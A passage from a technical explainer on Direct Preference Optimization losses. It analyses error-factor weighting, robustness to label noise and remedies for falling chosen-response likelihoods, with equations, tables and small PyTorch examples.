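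These figures don't rank the losses in general. The SFT and DPO losses had a coefficient of 1, and the unlikelihood loss had a coefficient of 0.01. Each was added to the same KL penalty, so Adam could not cancel the difference between coefficients. DPO also summed log-probabilities over the answer's tokens, while the other two averaged them. With a different coefficient, the unlikelihood loss might have struck a better balance between changing the answer and keeping it the right kind of answer.

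Yoon and colleagues' own method specifies which tokens should gain probability. It takes the change in the model's logits when the question is negated, amplifies that change until another token overtakes the original answer, and trains the model to match the resulting distribution for the first token of the answer. On new questions from the training benchmark, the method changed 96.6% of answers, and 99.9% of the changed answers were of the right kind. Diversity was 86.5%.

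## Testing what the weight and each term contribute

Most comparisons between preference losses change several things at once, as the DPO paper's unlikelihood baseline did. Measuring what one part of the gradient contributes requires changing only that part and keeping the rest of training the same.

### Isolating the error factor

The error factor σ(−m) weakens the push on each pair as its margin grows, and it gives more of the remaining push to pairs with small or negative margins. An experiment could separate these two effects by replacing each error factor with the batch average, which keeps the overall weakening but removes the differences between pairs. If a batch held only pairs 1 and 2 from the earlier example, both would get 0.45 instead of 0.33 and 0.57. A constant 0.5 would remove both effects. Shuffling the error factors within the batch would keep their spread but no longer match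 each one to its pair's margin.

The surrogate loss, which treats the weight as a fixed number, makes all three changes easy. Here each input is a tensor with one entry per pair.

```python
def ablated(w, l, ref_w, ref_l, mode, beta=0.1):
    gap = (w - ref_w) - (l - ref_l)
    error = torch.sigmoid(-beta * gap).detach()
    if mode == "constant":
        error = torch.full_like(error, 0.5)
    elif mode == "batch mean":
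        error = error.mean().expand_as(error)
    elif mode == "shuffled":
        error = error[torch.randperm(len(error))]
    return -(beta * error * (w - l)).mean()
```

There seems to be no published experiment that holds the error factor constant and keeps the rest of DPO unchanged, though one may exist. The DPO paper's unlikelihood baseline with α = 1 comes closest.

*GAW-PO* (2026) varies the weights of individual tokens in the rejected response. Its learned weights average 0.489. Giving every rejected token that weight recovered much of the gain in stability, so a weaker unlikelihood term helped by itself. Models trained with the learned weights still scored 2.1 points higher than those trained with the uniform weight, and 3.4 points higher than those trained with random weights of about the same average. On HumanEval+, a coding test, the differences were 13 and 21 points. These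 runs change the balance between the two terms, so they don't show what the error factor contributes.

Varying β doesn't isolate the error factor's two effects either, because a larger β strengthens both. *ξ-DPO* (2026) also shows this for a length-averaged loss without a reference model. A very small β makes the weight nearly constant. At β = 0.001, the error factor is still 0.49 when the gap is 30 nats, though Adam's ε may shorten the steps when β is this small.

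### Why mislabelled pairs attract large weights

Label noise tests the error factor indirectly, because it shows what happens when the pairs with the largest weights are mislabelled. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Houliston, Pace and colleagues argue that DPO makes strong updates on mislabelled pairs. They expect the trained policy to favour the labelled winner of such a pair less than the reference does, which would make the gap negative and the error factor larger than 0.5.

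Every error factor is 0.5 at the first step, so a mislabelled pair gets no extra weight then. It gains weight later, as the policy learns the correct preference from similar pairs. Suppose 100 pairs are so alike that they share one margin, and 10 of them have swapped labels.

| Margin in the correct direction | Error factor, correct label | Error factor, swapped label | Share of the total push from swapped labels |
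|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 45% |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 50% |

At a margin of about 2.2 the two groups cancel, and the margin stops growing. In a real network each pair also has its own features, so the policy can memorise the swapped labels one by one. The weight on a swapped pair falls only after the policy has memorised its label. A correctly labelled pair that is difficult for the policy can have the same large weight, so a developer can't use the weight to identify wrong labels.

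Houliston and colleagues propose to weaken the updates on doubtful pairs. They use several reward models to estimate an uncertainty u for each response, and in their main derivation they multiply each implicit reward by e^(u/τ), where τ is a temperature. If both responses are equally uncertain, this amounts to a larger β for that pair. With a factor of 1.3 and β = 0.1, the pair weight starts at 0.065 instead of 0.05, and at a gap of −20 it is 0.121 instead of 0.088. The loss therefore strengthens the updates it was meant to weaken, except on pairs that the policy already separates well. The paper's summary table has e^(−u/τ), which would fit the stated aim better. The paper reports improvements over DPO with GPT-2 Medium, but the printed formula doesn't explain them.

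### Label-smoothed and robust DPO

If a known share ε of the labels is wrong, the loss itself can allow for it. Label-smoothed DPO, also called conservative DPO, treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε:

L = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m).

Differentiating with respect to m and changing the sign gives

(1 − ε)σ(−m) − εσ(m) = σ(−m) − ε,

because σ(m) and σ(−m) add up to 1. The pair weight is β times this. It reaches zero when the error factor equals ε, at m = log((1 − ε)/ε), and is negative beyond that. Smoothing therefore gives DPO a finite target like IPO's. At ε = 0.1 the target margin is 2.2, or a gap of 22 nats when β = 0.1.

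Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that this loss is biased. Averaged over random label swaps, it doesn't equal the DPO loss on the correct labels. Their robust DPO subtracts the loss for the opposite label instead of adding it:

L = [−(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

The same differentiation gives [(1 − ε)σ(−m) + εσ(m)]/(1 − 2ε), which simplifies to

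σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε).

Smoothing subtracts a constant from the error factor, and robust DPO adds a constant to it. The table gives each pair weight divided by β, for ε = 0.1.

| Margin m | DPO | Label-smoothed DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.14 |

It may seem odd that a method for noisy labels should push harder on every pair, including the mislabelled ones. The reason is that the added constant cancels the swapped labels on average. Let m be the margin in the correct direction and c the constant ε/(1 − 2ε). Correctly labelled pairs make up a share 1 − ε and push towards the correct order with weight σ(−m) + c. Swapped pairs make up a share ε and push the other way with weight σ(m) + c. The net push is

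(1 − ε)[σ(−m) + c] − ε[σ(m) + c] = σ(−m) − ε + (1 − 2ε)c = σ(−m),

which is the DPO push on clean data.

In the example with 100 similar pairs, the swapped labels supply 45% of the total push under DPO at a margin of 2, and 31% under robust DPO. Under label-smoothed DPO they supply 82%, because smoothing removes most of the weight from the pairs that the policy has learned and only a little from the swapped ones. Smoothing limits how far the policy can move, since the margin stops at about 1.5, but it does not reduce the relative influence of wrong labels.

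Robust DPO relies on averaging over many similar pairs. If the network can fit every pair separately, the label errors don't cancel, and the policy learns the swapped labels faster than it would under DPO. The weight also never falls below βc, so the loss on a single pair has no lower bound and the pair keeps affecting the policy however well it is fitted. Chowdhury and colleagues' theory covers policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, apart from normalisation, and data from a reference with good coverage. Under these conditions, the bound on the policy's shortfall grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.25 at a 10% error rate and 5 at 40%. They assume that ε is known, and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice.

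They also swapped labels at random in two datasets, IMDb film reviews and Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless comparisons. DPO still worked with noisy labels in some settings but became much worse at high error rates, and robust DPO did better than both DPO and label smoothing. Random swaps fit robust DPO's assumptions, but human errors probably cluster on close or confusing pairs, where they may not cancel out as well.

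Another approach learns a weight for each pair during training. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) compares learned weights with a fixed sigmoid weight on TL;DR. With 20% noise, the learned weights won 61.6% of comparisons and the fixed ones 55.0%. With 30% noise, the figures were 61.1% and 61.5%. Differences of a few points in this experiment may be due to chance, because the fixed weight did better with more wrong labels than with fewer. Neither version uses a constant weight, so the comparison can't replace the missing test of the error factor.

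### A small weight doesn't mean a correct ranking

Even with perfect labels, a low error factor does not mean that the model assigns the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Suppose the reference assigns log-probabilities of −60 to the chosen response and −40 to the rejected one, and training moves them to −57 and −44. The gap is 3 + 4 = 7. At β = 0.1, the error factor has fallen to 0.33 and the loss from 0.69 to 0.40, the same values as for pair 1. But the rejected response's log-probability is still 13 nats higher, so it is about 440,000 times as probable as the chosen one.

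The order reverses only when the gap exceeds the reference's preference for the rejected response, here 20 nats. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* shows more generally that the policy ranks a pair correctly only if the pair's DPO loss is at most −log σ(βc), where c is the reference's log-probability for the rejected response minus that for the chosen one. With β = 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.13 when c = 20 and to 0.007 when c = 50. At a loss of 0.007, the error factor is also about 0.007, so the pair contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

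The same study measured how often finished models rank pairs correctly by their own log-probabilities. The table gives its results on the AlpacaFarm validation set. The last column shows the ranking accuracy that perfect optimisation of the training objective would have achieved, as the median over a range of β.

| Model | Correct, summed log-probability | Correct, average per token | Ideal, summed |
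|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 54% | 99% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 53% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 54% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 53% | 99% |

Length explains part of the poor result, since chosen responses are usually longer. Even with averaging over tokens, the models do only slightly better than guessing.

The researchers trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic-HH, using three random seeds for each. The loss fell and the margins grew throughout training. But at the lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. It mostly widened the margin on pairs already ranked correctly. The pairs hardest to correct tended to be much longer than the others. All runs used one dataset, so the 10% figure may not hold for others.

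A wrong ranking is not always a fault in the model, because DPO trains for a change relative to the reference, and the policy might never write either response. In a further test with Pythia 2.8B, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in DPO training. Later, as the parameters moved further from the reference, accuracy continued to rise while the win rate fell. To track rankings, a developer can count the pairs for which log π(y_w|x) exceeds log π(y_l|x), since the accuracy in most DPO training logs counts positive margins instead.

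### Measuring each term during training

The two terms are easier to separate than the two effects of the error factor, because the gradient of the loss is the sum of the two terms' gradients. Wang and colleagues use this to test which term moves the model towards its final answers. They have the fully trained model answer a set of held-out prompts, always picking the most likely next token, and call these answers endpoints. For earlier checkpoints, they calculate whether a small step on each term would make the endpoints more or less likely.

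The two terms' scores are the two parts of the earlier first-order formula for a response outside the pair, applied to the endpoint. A positive score means the term makes the endpoint more likely. Wang and colleagues averaged the gradients over 500 preference pairs and 500 endpoints before taking the inner products. They checked the scores against actual small gradient steps and found almost perfect agreement.

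They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B and Qwen3 1.7B on ordinary chat data and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback with β = 0.1. The familiar prompts were held out from UltraFeedback. The unfamiliar prompts were requests for help from Anthropic-HH, which resemble the training prompts but come from a different collection. The table shows the direction in which each term moved the model.

| Prompts and stage | Likelihood term | Unlikelihood term | Both together |
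|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Towards the endpoints | No clear effect | Towards |
| Unfamiliar, early | Towards | Away | Towards |
| Unfamiliar, later | Away | Towards | Towards |

The reversal on unfamiliar prompts occurred in both models. For Qwen it came between steps 120 and 150, and it remained when the researchers sampled the endpoints at random instead of taking the most likely tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that the unlikelihood term may help DPO generalise beyond its training prompts. Squeezing alone wouldn't lead us to expect the effect on the endpoints to change direction.

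Gradient entanglement offers a less dramatic explanation. The chosen and rejected gradients overlap, so an endpoint gradient that is similar to one is usually similar to the other, and the two scores then have opposite signs. Suppose the inner products with the endpoint gradient are 5 for the chosen response and 4 for the rejected one. Leaving out the pair weight, the scores are +5 and −4, which total +1. If the inner products later become −4 and −5, the scores are −4 and +5, and the total is still +1. The terms have swapped roles because the endpoints now relate differently to what the two responses share, but the difference between the responses, which decides the combined step, is the same. The final model's answers may by then have moved away from the dataset's style, so that making any UltraFeedback response more likely makes these answers less likely.

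The endpoints are the answers that this particular run ended with, good or bad, so a term that moves the model towards them isn't necessarily improving it. A positive combined score is also unsurprising, since the final model by definition gives them a high probability, but it isn't guaranteed. For PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, the combined score was slightly below zero.

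The calculation is also a first-order approximation for a plain gradient step, while the models were trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. The check against real steps used plain gradient steps too, so it doesn't cover AdamW's rescaling and running averages. The probed DPO models had at most 2.8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the reversal occurs in much larger models, or when.

### Removing one term early or late

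A term that moves the model away from the endpoints might hinder training, or it might usefully restrain the other term. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing each term at the stage when its score was negative. To remove the unlikelihood term, they trained from the SFT model with the likelihood term alone, up to step 3,000 for Pythia and step 120 for Qwen. To remove the likelihood term, they continued from a DPO checkpoint with the unlikelihood term alone, starting at step 6,000 for Pythia and step 180 for Qwen. They didn't rescale the remaining term. They used GPT-5.5 to compare the resulting models' answers on AlpacaEval with those of the SFT model.

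Both removals lowered the win rate. Wang and colleagues conclude that each term usefully restrains the other when its own score is negative. The result shows that the opposing term helped, but there are simpler explanations than restraint. Without the unlikelihood term, early training is a weighted form of SFT on the chosen responses, which also makes similar rejected responses more likely. Without the likelihood term, late training is a form of direct minimisation with no positive target.

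The experiment did not test removing each term at the stage when its score is positive. If that hurt performance more than the removals already tested, the scores would have predicted something about a term's value. If it hurt performance equally, the experiment would show only that DPO needs both terms throughout. Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the scheduled method that Wang and colleagues propose also begins with the likelihood term alone for some models, and it achieved a higher final win rate than DPO. A lower score at an early checkpoint may therefore not last to the end of training.

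### The same data with and without an unlikelihood term

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested the unlikelihood term more broadly in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. Using the same fixed training data, they compared losses that push the likelihood of some responses down with losses that only push likelihoods up. They call the downward push a negative gradient.

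Their most controlled comparison uses an artificial task in which a policy writes sequences of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and a known formula gives the reward. One method trained only on the best of several responses. Adding an unlikelihood term, which lowers the likelihood of the worse responses, improved its performance considerably and brought it close to IPO's. Little else changed, so the improvement is good evidence that the term helps.

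DPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen responses depended on how often the reference model already produced good responses. In tests with language models, the researchers based the reward on response length. DPO did much better than SFT when the reward favoured very short responses, which the reference model rarely wrote. The two did about equally well when it favoured responses of average length. Raising the likelihood of good examples is enough if the reference model already produces many of them, but it shifts probability slowly if they are rare.

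In realistic tests with Pythia 1.4B on AlpacaFarm and Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, models trained with DPO also scored higher under separate reward models than models trained with SFT on the chosen responses. These comparisons are weaker evidence about the unlikelihood term alone, because DPO also adds a changing weight.

DPO can win without making the chosen responses more likely. On AlpacaFarm it made both responses less likely, while on UltraFeedback it made the chosen one more likely and the rejected one less likely. SFT on the chosen responses made both more likely on both datasets. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference between the DPO runs to UltraFeedback's data, which often pairs responses from models of different ability, and to the larger model used with it. The runs differ in both respects, so comparing them doesn't reveal which matters more. In the artificial task, where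 the researchers varied only the number of prompts, the chosen responses became more likely with few prompts and less likely with many.

The same paper proves that an unlikelihood term raises the likelihood of the chosen response further if the two gradients have an inner product of zero or less, which agrees with the one-pair formula. But the inner product was positive in most of the language-model measurements described earlier, so the term's benefit in such runs must come from the larger gap or from responses outside the pair.

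### Who wrote the responses

If an experiment applies DPO to a model's own samples and SFT to samples from another source, any difference in results could come from the loss or the data. Tajwar and colleagues therefore also kept the loss fixed and varied how recent the samples were. Using PPO, they changed the number of responses the policy generated before each round of updates. With fewer responses per round, the policy trained on samples from a more recent version of itself. This helped when the reward favoured very short responses and made little difference when it favoured responses of average length.

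They then combined fresh samples with the unlikelihood term. The current policy wrote several responses to each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the resulting pairs. In the tasks that favoured short responses, this worked better than DPO on fixed data and better than methods that used fresh samples without an unlikelihood term, so each component added something that the other did not. They had trained the reward model on the same preference data, so the fresh samples needed no new human judgments.

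Wang and colleagues also probed an online DPO run, in which Qwen3 1.7B generated new pairs before every update. The likelihood and unlikelihood terms reversed their roles much as they had on fixed data. PPO, which also trains on fresh samples, did not show this reversal. This suggests that the pattern depends more on the DPO loss and its pairs than on the source of the text, although the evidence includes only one online DPO run.

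Cai and colleagues varied only the source of the rejected responses. They trained Qwen2.5 students with 7 to 72 billion parameters on a stronger model's answers using SFT, then trained them with DPO. For the coding tasks, GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, and every rejected response failed at least one test. The rejected responses came either from the student itself, before or after SFT, or from a smaller model. In all 18 combinations of student and smaller model, the smaller model's rejects gave better results than either kind of self-written reject. In a separate test, a 14B student solved 59.7% of new problems when all the rejects came from the original version of itself. The figure rose to 63.3% as the share of rejects from a 1B Llama model increased to 100%.

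The loss, the chosen responses and the amount of training were the same throughout, and every error factor starts at 0.5 regardless of who wrote the rejected response. The improvement must therefore come from the gradients of the rejected responses and from how the margins, and with them the weights, change afterwards.

When Cai and colleagues replaced each rejected response with gibberish of the same length, DPO gained little over continued training on the chosen responses, possibly because the policy separates such pairs quickly and their weights soon fade. Failed programs written for other prompts worked better than gibberish, and so did programs with their tokens in random order. Part of the unlikelihood term's benefit therefore doesn't depend on the particular mistake in a rejected response, but the response does need to contain material from the task.

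The researchers also drew many rejects from each source and selected those that were either more or less likely under the reference model. The less likely rejects gave better results for every source, for example 63.1% against 61.9% when a 1.5B model wrote them. This conflicts with the advice, based on squeezing, to avoid pushing down responses that are already unlikely. Cai and colleagues think that the likelier rejects were often nearly correct, so they shared most of their features with a correct program and provided little contrast. In these tasks, the benefit of a clearer contrast with the chosen response may have outweighed the harm from squeezing.

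Cai and colleagues' result also seems to conflict with the finding that a policy learns best from its own recent samples, but the training data differed. In Tajwar and colleagues' experiments, the policy wrote both responses and kept writing new ones as it changed. Cai and colleagues paired a fixed set of rejected responses, written by the model itself, with chosen responses from a much stronger model. Whether a model's own text makes good training data seems to depend on what it is paired with. Cai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pan and others, which found that the quality of the chosen response often matters more than the contrast within the pair or the use of the policy's own samples. Their own experiment can't test this because it never changed the chosen responses.

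## Changing the coefficients when training goes wrong

If a training log shows the likelihoods moving the wrong way, a developer can change the data or change the loss. Most of the modified losses keep DPO's two gradients and alter the numbers in front of them. With a coefficient d_w on the chosen gradient and d_l on the rejected one, the earlier first-order formulas for the change in each log-probability become

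chosen: η(d_w‖g_w‖² − d_l⟨g_w, g_l⟩)
rejected: η(d_w⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − d_l‖g_l‖²).

The table applies this to the earlier pair, with squared norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5. With β = 0.1 and an error factor of 0.5, both DPO coefficients are 0.05. The added likelihood loss on the chosen response has strength α, and the table gives changes as multiples of the learning rate.

| Loss | d_w | d_l | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
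|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.20 | +0.15 |
| DPO plus likelihood loss, α = 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.05 | +0.05 | −0.075 | +0.125 |
| DPO plus likelihood loss, α = 1 | 1.05 | 0.05 | +3.95 | +4.80 | −0.85 |
| DPO with the rejected coefficient halved | 0.05 | 0.025 | +0.075 | +0.025 | +0.05 |

For this pair, DPO makes both responses less likely. Adding a small likelihood loss makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, which happens only when d_w/d_l is between 1.25 and 1.8. Halving DPO's rejected coefficient raises this ratio to 2, so both responses become more likely. At α = 1, the rejected response gains more than the chosen one, so the gap between them shrinks. A small DPO step on a single pair can't shrink its gap, but this guarantee depends on equal coefficients.

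A ratio only slightly above 1 can be enough in practice. SPPO has such a ratio, and its loss pulls the chosen log-probability towards a large positive target and the rejected one towards a large negative target. In the TL;DR runs of Yuan and colleagues, SPPO made the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The most direct remedy adds an SFT loss on the chosen response. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, credit it to several papers from 2024, including *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* by Pang and colleagues. The loss is

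L = −log σ(m) − α log π(y_w|x),

and its coefficients are

chosen: βσ(−m) + α
rejected: βσ(−m).

The added loss doesn't contain the rejected response, so the formula for the rejected coefficient is the same as in DPO. The coefficient's value can still change, because the added loss on the chosen response affects how fast the margin grows.

The coefficient α stays constant as the pair weight falls. Cho and colleagues point out that with the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the likelihood loss contributes at least ten times as much to the chosen coefficient as DPO does. At the first step it contributes twenty times as much. Since Adam removes most of the overall gradient scale, such a run is close to SFT on the chosen responses with a small preference correction. A fixed α also can't keep a pair in its separating range. For the pair in the table, α has to be between 0.25 and 0.8 times the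 pair weight, which is 0.0125 to 0.04 at the start and 0.00125 to 0.004 once the pair weight has fallen to 0.005.

These figures assume the code sums log-probabilities over tokens. If it instead averages the likelihood loss over a 200-token response, α = 1 adds only 0.005 to the coefficient on the summed log-probability. A value of α copied from another codebase can therefore be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

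Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs. With α = 1, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended. But the chosen probabilities moved towards 100%, and the policy ended far from the reference model. Training for so long on so little data exaggerates this drift, though it shows the direction in which the loss pushes the policy. The refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, who did not develop the method, is evidence that the added term can help.

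DPOP, the loss that Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug*, adds a penalty only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference. Let r_w and r_l be the two log-ratios and κ the strength of the penalty. The loss is −log σ(s), with

s = β[r_w − r_l − κ max(0, −r_w)].

While r_w is positive, this is DPO. When r_w is negative, the coefficients are

chosen: (1 + κ)βσ(−s)
rejected: βσ(−s).

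Yuan and colleagues group DPOP with the losses that don't change the rejected coefficient, but its penalty is inside σ and affects both coefficients. A penalty lowers s, which raises the error factor. Policy B from the first worked example has r_w = −1 and r_l = −4. At β = 0.1 and κ = 50, the κ value Yuan and colleagues used, the penalty lowers s from 0.3 to −4.7. The rejected coefficient rises from 0.043 to 0.099, and the chosen one from 0.043 to 5.05.

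The penalty therefore has no effect at the first step, when r_w is zero, but pushes the chosen response up hard as soon as r_w turns negative. The push disappears once the response is back at its reference likelihood, so r_w should hover around zero on pairs where DPO would lower the chosen response's likelihood. Cho and colleagues saw something like this in a small artificial task, where DPOP kept one chosen response at almost exactly its reference probability.

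They also object that the penalty becomes substantial only when the chosen probability approaches zero, but that depends on κ. At κ = 50, a 10% fall in the chosen probability lowers s by about 0.5, and the chosen coefficient is 51 times the rejected one as soon as the penalty applies. Cho and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both found that DPOP made the chosen responses more likely in language models. Because neither group developed the method, this is some of the better-supported evidence for any of these remedies. However, it concerns likelihoods and shows little about whether the model's answers improve.

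### When the push on the rejected response is too strong

Instead of adding to the chosen coefficient, a loss can reduce the rejected one. *DPO-Shift* multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a factor f below 1, so that

s = β(r_w − f r_l),

with coefficients

chosen: βσ(−s)
rejected: fβσ(−s).

The factor is the same for every pair, though it may follow a schedule. At the first step, f = 0.5 gives the last row of the table above.

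Scaling the rejected log-ratio reliably changes the balance between the two gradients, but later in training it may not reduce the rejected coefficient in absolute terms. Suppose r_w = 1 and r_l = −20. Under DPO with β = 0.1, the margin is 2.1 and both coefficients are 0.011. With f = 0.5, s is only 1.1, so the error factor is larger. The chosen coefficient is then 0.025 and the rejected one 0.012, slightly more than under DPO.

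*Gradient-Gated DPO* uses the same loss with a separate f for each pair. The paper argues that pushing a rejected response down is useful until the response becomes very unlikely, after which it mainly causes squeezing. The factor, or gate, is

f = σ(k(u − τ)),

where u is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities under the current policy. The code detaches the gate, so training can't lower the loss by manipulating it. With the paper's settings of k = 50 and τ = 0.1, the gate is 0.99 at u = 0.2, 0.5 at u = 0.1 and 0.08 at u = 0.05. Its minimum is 0.007. A second version replaces the mean with the 10th percentile of the token probabilities and sets τ to 0.005. Its gate never falls below 0.44, so it weakens the push by little more than half.

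Unlike DPO's pair weight, the gate depends on the rejected response's current likelihood, not on how far that likelihood has moved from the reference. So a rejected response that is already very unlikely when training starts gets a small coefficient from the first step.

The paper compares several losses on Pythia 410M, trained on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. The table gives the changes in log-probability since SFT. "Unrelated" refers to responses outside the pair.

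| Loss | Gap | Chosen | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| *DPO-Shift* | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Gated DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

*DPO-Shift* hardly differed from DPO in this test, which its developers did not run. The result depends on f, since DPO-Shift with f near 1 is almost the same as DPO. The gate stopped the chosen likelihood from falling but made the gap smaller. IPO reached the same gap with only a slight fall in the chosen likelihood, so much of the benefit may come simply from separating the pairs less.

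The threshold τ also needs tuning. With τ = 0.03 and a longer SFT stage, the gate barely activated on this model, and the chosen log-probability still fell by 5.4. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports that judges consistently favoured gated models, but those results come from the method's developers. In Cai and colleagues' coding experiments, less likely rejected responses gave better results. This suggests a possible drawback, because a gate would weaken the gradient on those pairs.

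Cho and colleagues weaken the push in a third way. Their bounded DPO replaces the policy's probability of the rejected response with a mixture, a share ρ of the policy's probability and 1 − ρ of the reference's. In log-ratios,

s = β[r_w − log(ρe^(r_l) + 1 − ρ)].

The chosen coefficient is βσ(−s). The rejected coefficient is the same number multiplied by

ρe^(r_l) / (ρe^(r_l) + 1 − ρ).

At the recommended ρ = 0.5, this factor is σ(r_l). It starts at 0.5, falls to 0.05 when r_l = −3, and is below 0.0001 when r_l = −10. Because r_l is the log-ratio of a whole response, an average fall of 0.015 nats per token over 200 tokens is enough to bring it to −3 and remove most of the push.

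From then on, the loss is close to SFT on the chosen response with a shrinking weight. However unlikely the rejected response becomes, it can add at most −β log(1 − ρ) to s, which is 0.07 at β = 0.1. For s to reach 1, the chosen log-ratio must rise by more than 9 nats. Bounded DPO therefore depends on the chosen responses being worth imitating. If they are only the better of two mediocre samples, the loss pushes the policy towards mediocre text.

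The bound also limits how far the probability of the chosen response can fall. If the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, s never falls below zero, so r_w is at least log(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5, the chosen probability can at most halve. The proof considers each pair separately, but in a real run the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, and the guarantee no longer applies to those pairs.

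The following code computes the coefficients of these losses for policy B. It differentiates with respect to the log-ratios, which differ from the log-probabilities only by constants.

```python
import torch
from torch.nn.functional import logsigmoid

b = 0.1
losses = {
    "DPO":        lambda w, l: -logsigmoid(b * (w - l)),
    "likelihood": lambda w, l: -logsigmoid(b * (w - l)) - 0.025 * w,
    "DPOP":       lambda w, l: -logsigmoid(b * (w - l - 50 * torch.relu(-w))),
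    "shift":      lambda w, l: -logsigmoid(b * (w - 0.5 * l)),
    "bounded":    lambda w, l: -logsigmoid(b * (w - torch.log(0.5 * l.exp() + 0.5))),
}
for name, loss in losses.items():
    w = torch.tensor(-1.0, requires_grad=True)
    l = torch.tensor(-4.0, requires_grad=True)
    loss(w, l).backward()
    print(f"{name:11}{-w.grad.item():.4f}  {l.grad.item():.4f}")

# DPO        0.0426  0.0426
# likelihood 0.0676  0.0426
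# DPOP       5.0540  0.0991
# shift      0.0475  0.0238
# bounded    0.0508  0.0009
```

Cho and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback with four of the losses and compared them on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. They also trained the smaller model on reasoning data and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Loss | IFEval, Qwen2.5 0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5 0.5B |
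|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO plus likelihood loss | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded DPO scored highest in each column, but each score comes from a single run. IFEval has 541 prompts, so chance alone can move a score by about two points. Correcting the likelihoods doesn't guarantee a better model, since the likelihood loss and DPOP each did worse than DPO in one column even though both had raised the chosen likelihood in the long UltraFeedback run.

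### Whether the rejected gradient explodes

Cho and colleagues give another reason for bounding the loss. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the rejected response's probability p and get

βσ(−m)/p,

which grows without limit as p approaches zero. They conclude that DPO, DPOP and DPO plus a likelihood loss can all produce unbounded updates and numerical problems.

The derivative is correct, but its growth cancels in the gradient with respect to the parameters. Since ∇p equals p∇log p, that gradient is βσ(−m)∇log p. Its coefficient never exceeds β, and ∇log p is also bounded.

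Suppose p falls from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻⁴⁰, both ordinary values for a whole response, while the chosen probability stays fixed. When the margin is large, the error factor is roughly proportional to p^β, so at β = 0.1 the coefficient on ∇log p falls to a hundredth of its value. The derivative with respect to p grows by a factor of 10¹⁸, but the update scales with the coefficient, not with this derivative. The growth is also unlikely to cause numerical problems, because training code normally works with log-probabilities and never divides by p.

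Several arguments in the literature use the exploding gradient, and they fare differently without it:

- Bounded DPO doesn't need the mixture to prevent an infinite update. It still changes training, because its rejected coefficient really does fade within a few nats. The bound on the chosen probability and the benchmark results don't use the claim.
- Cho and colleagues also argue that the steepness of the logarithm near zero lets the rejected response dominate DPO and DPOP. In DPO the two coefficients are equal, and in DPOP the chosen one is larger while the penalty is on. If the rejected response dominates, the cause must be the size of its gradient.
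- Xiao and colleagues and Yan and colleagues use the explosion to explain why chosen responses become less likely. The declines they measured are real, but the explanation has to come from unequal gradient norms and gradient entanglement.
- The case for gating doesn't depend on the claim, because it rests on squeezing. DPO's trouble with unlikely responses is that its push fades too slowly. At β = 0.1, making a rejected response ten times less likely reduces a small pair weight by only about 20%.

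### When the two responses share most of their tokens

If two responses are nearly the same text, their gradients overlap so much that one fixed ratio of coefficients is unlikely to suit every pair. Yuan and colleagues suggest dividing each gradient by its own norm. With w for DPO's pair weight, the coefficients become

chosen: w/‖g_w‖
rejected: w/‖g_l‖.

If c is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, the chosen log-probability changes by ηw‖g_w‖(1 − c) and the rejected one by −ηw‖g_l‖(1 − c). Since c is at most 1, to first order the chosen response can't become less likely and the rejected one can't become more likely. For the pair in the first table, the norms are 2 and 3 and c is 5/6. The ratio of the coefficients is 1.5, which is inside the separating range, and the log-probabilities change by +0.017η and −0.025η.

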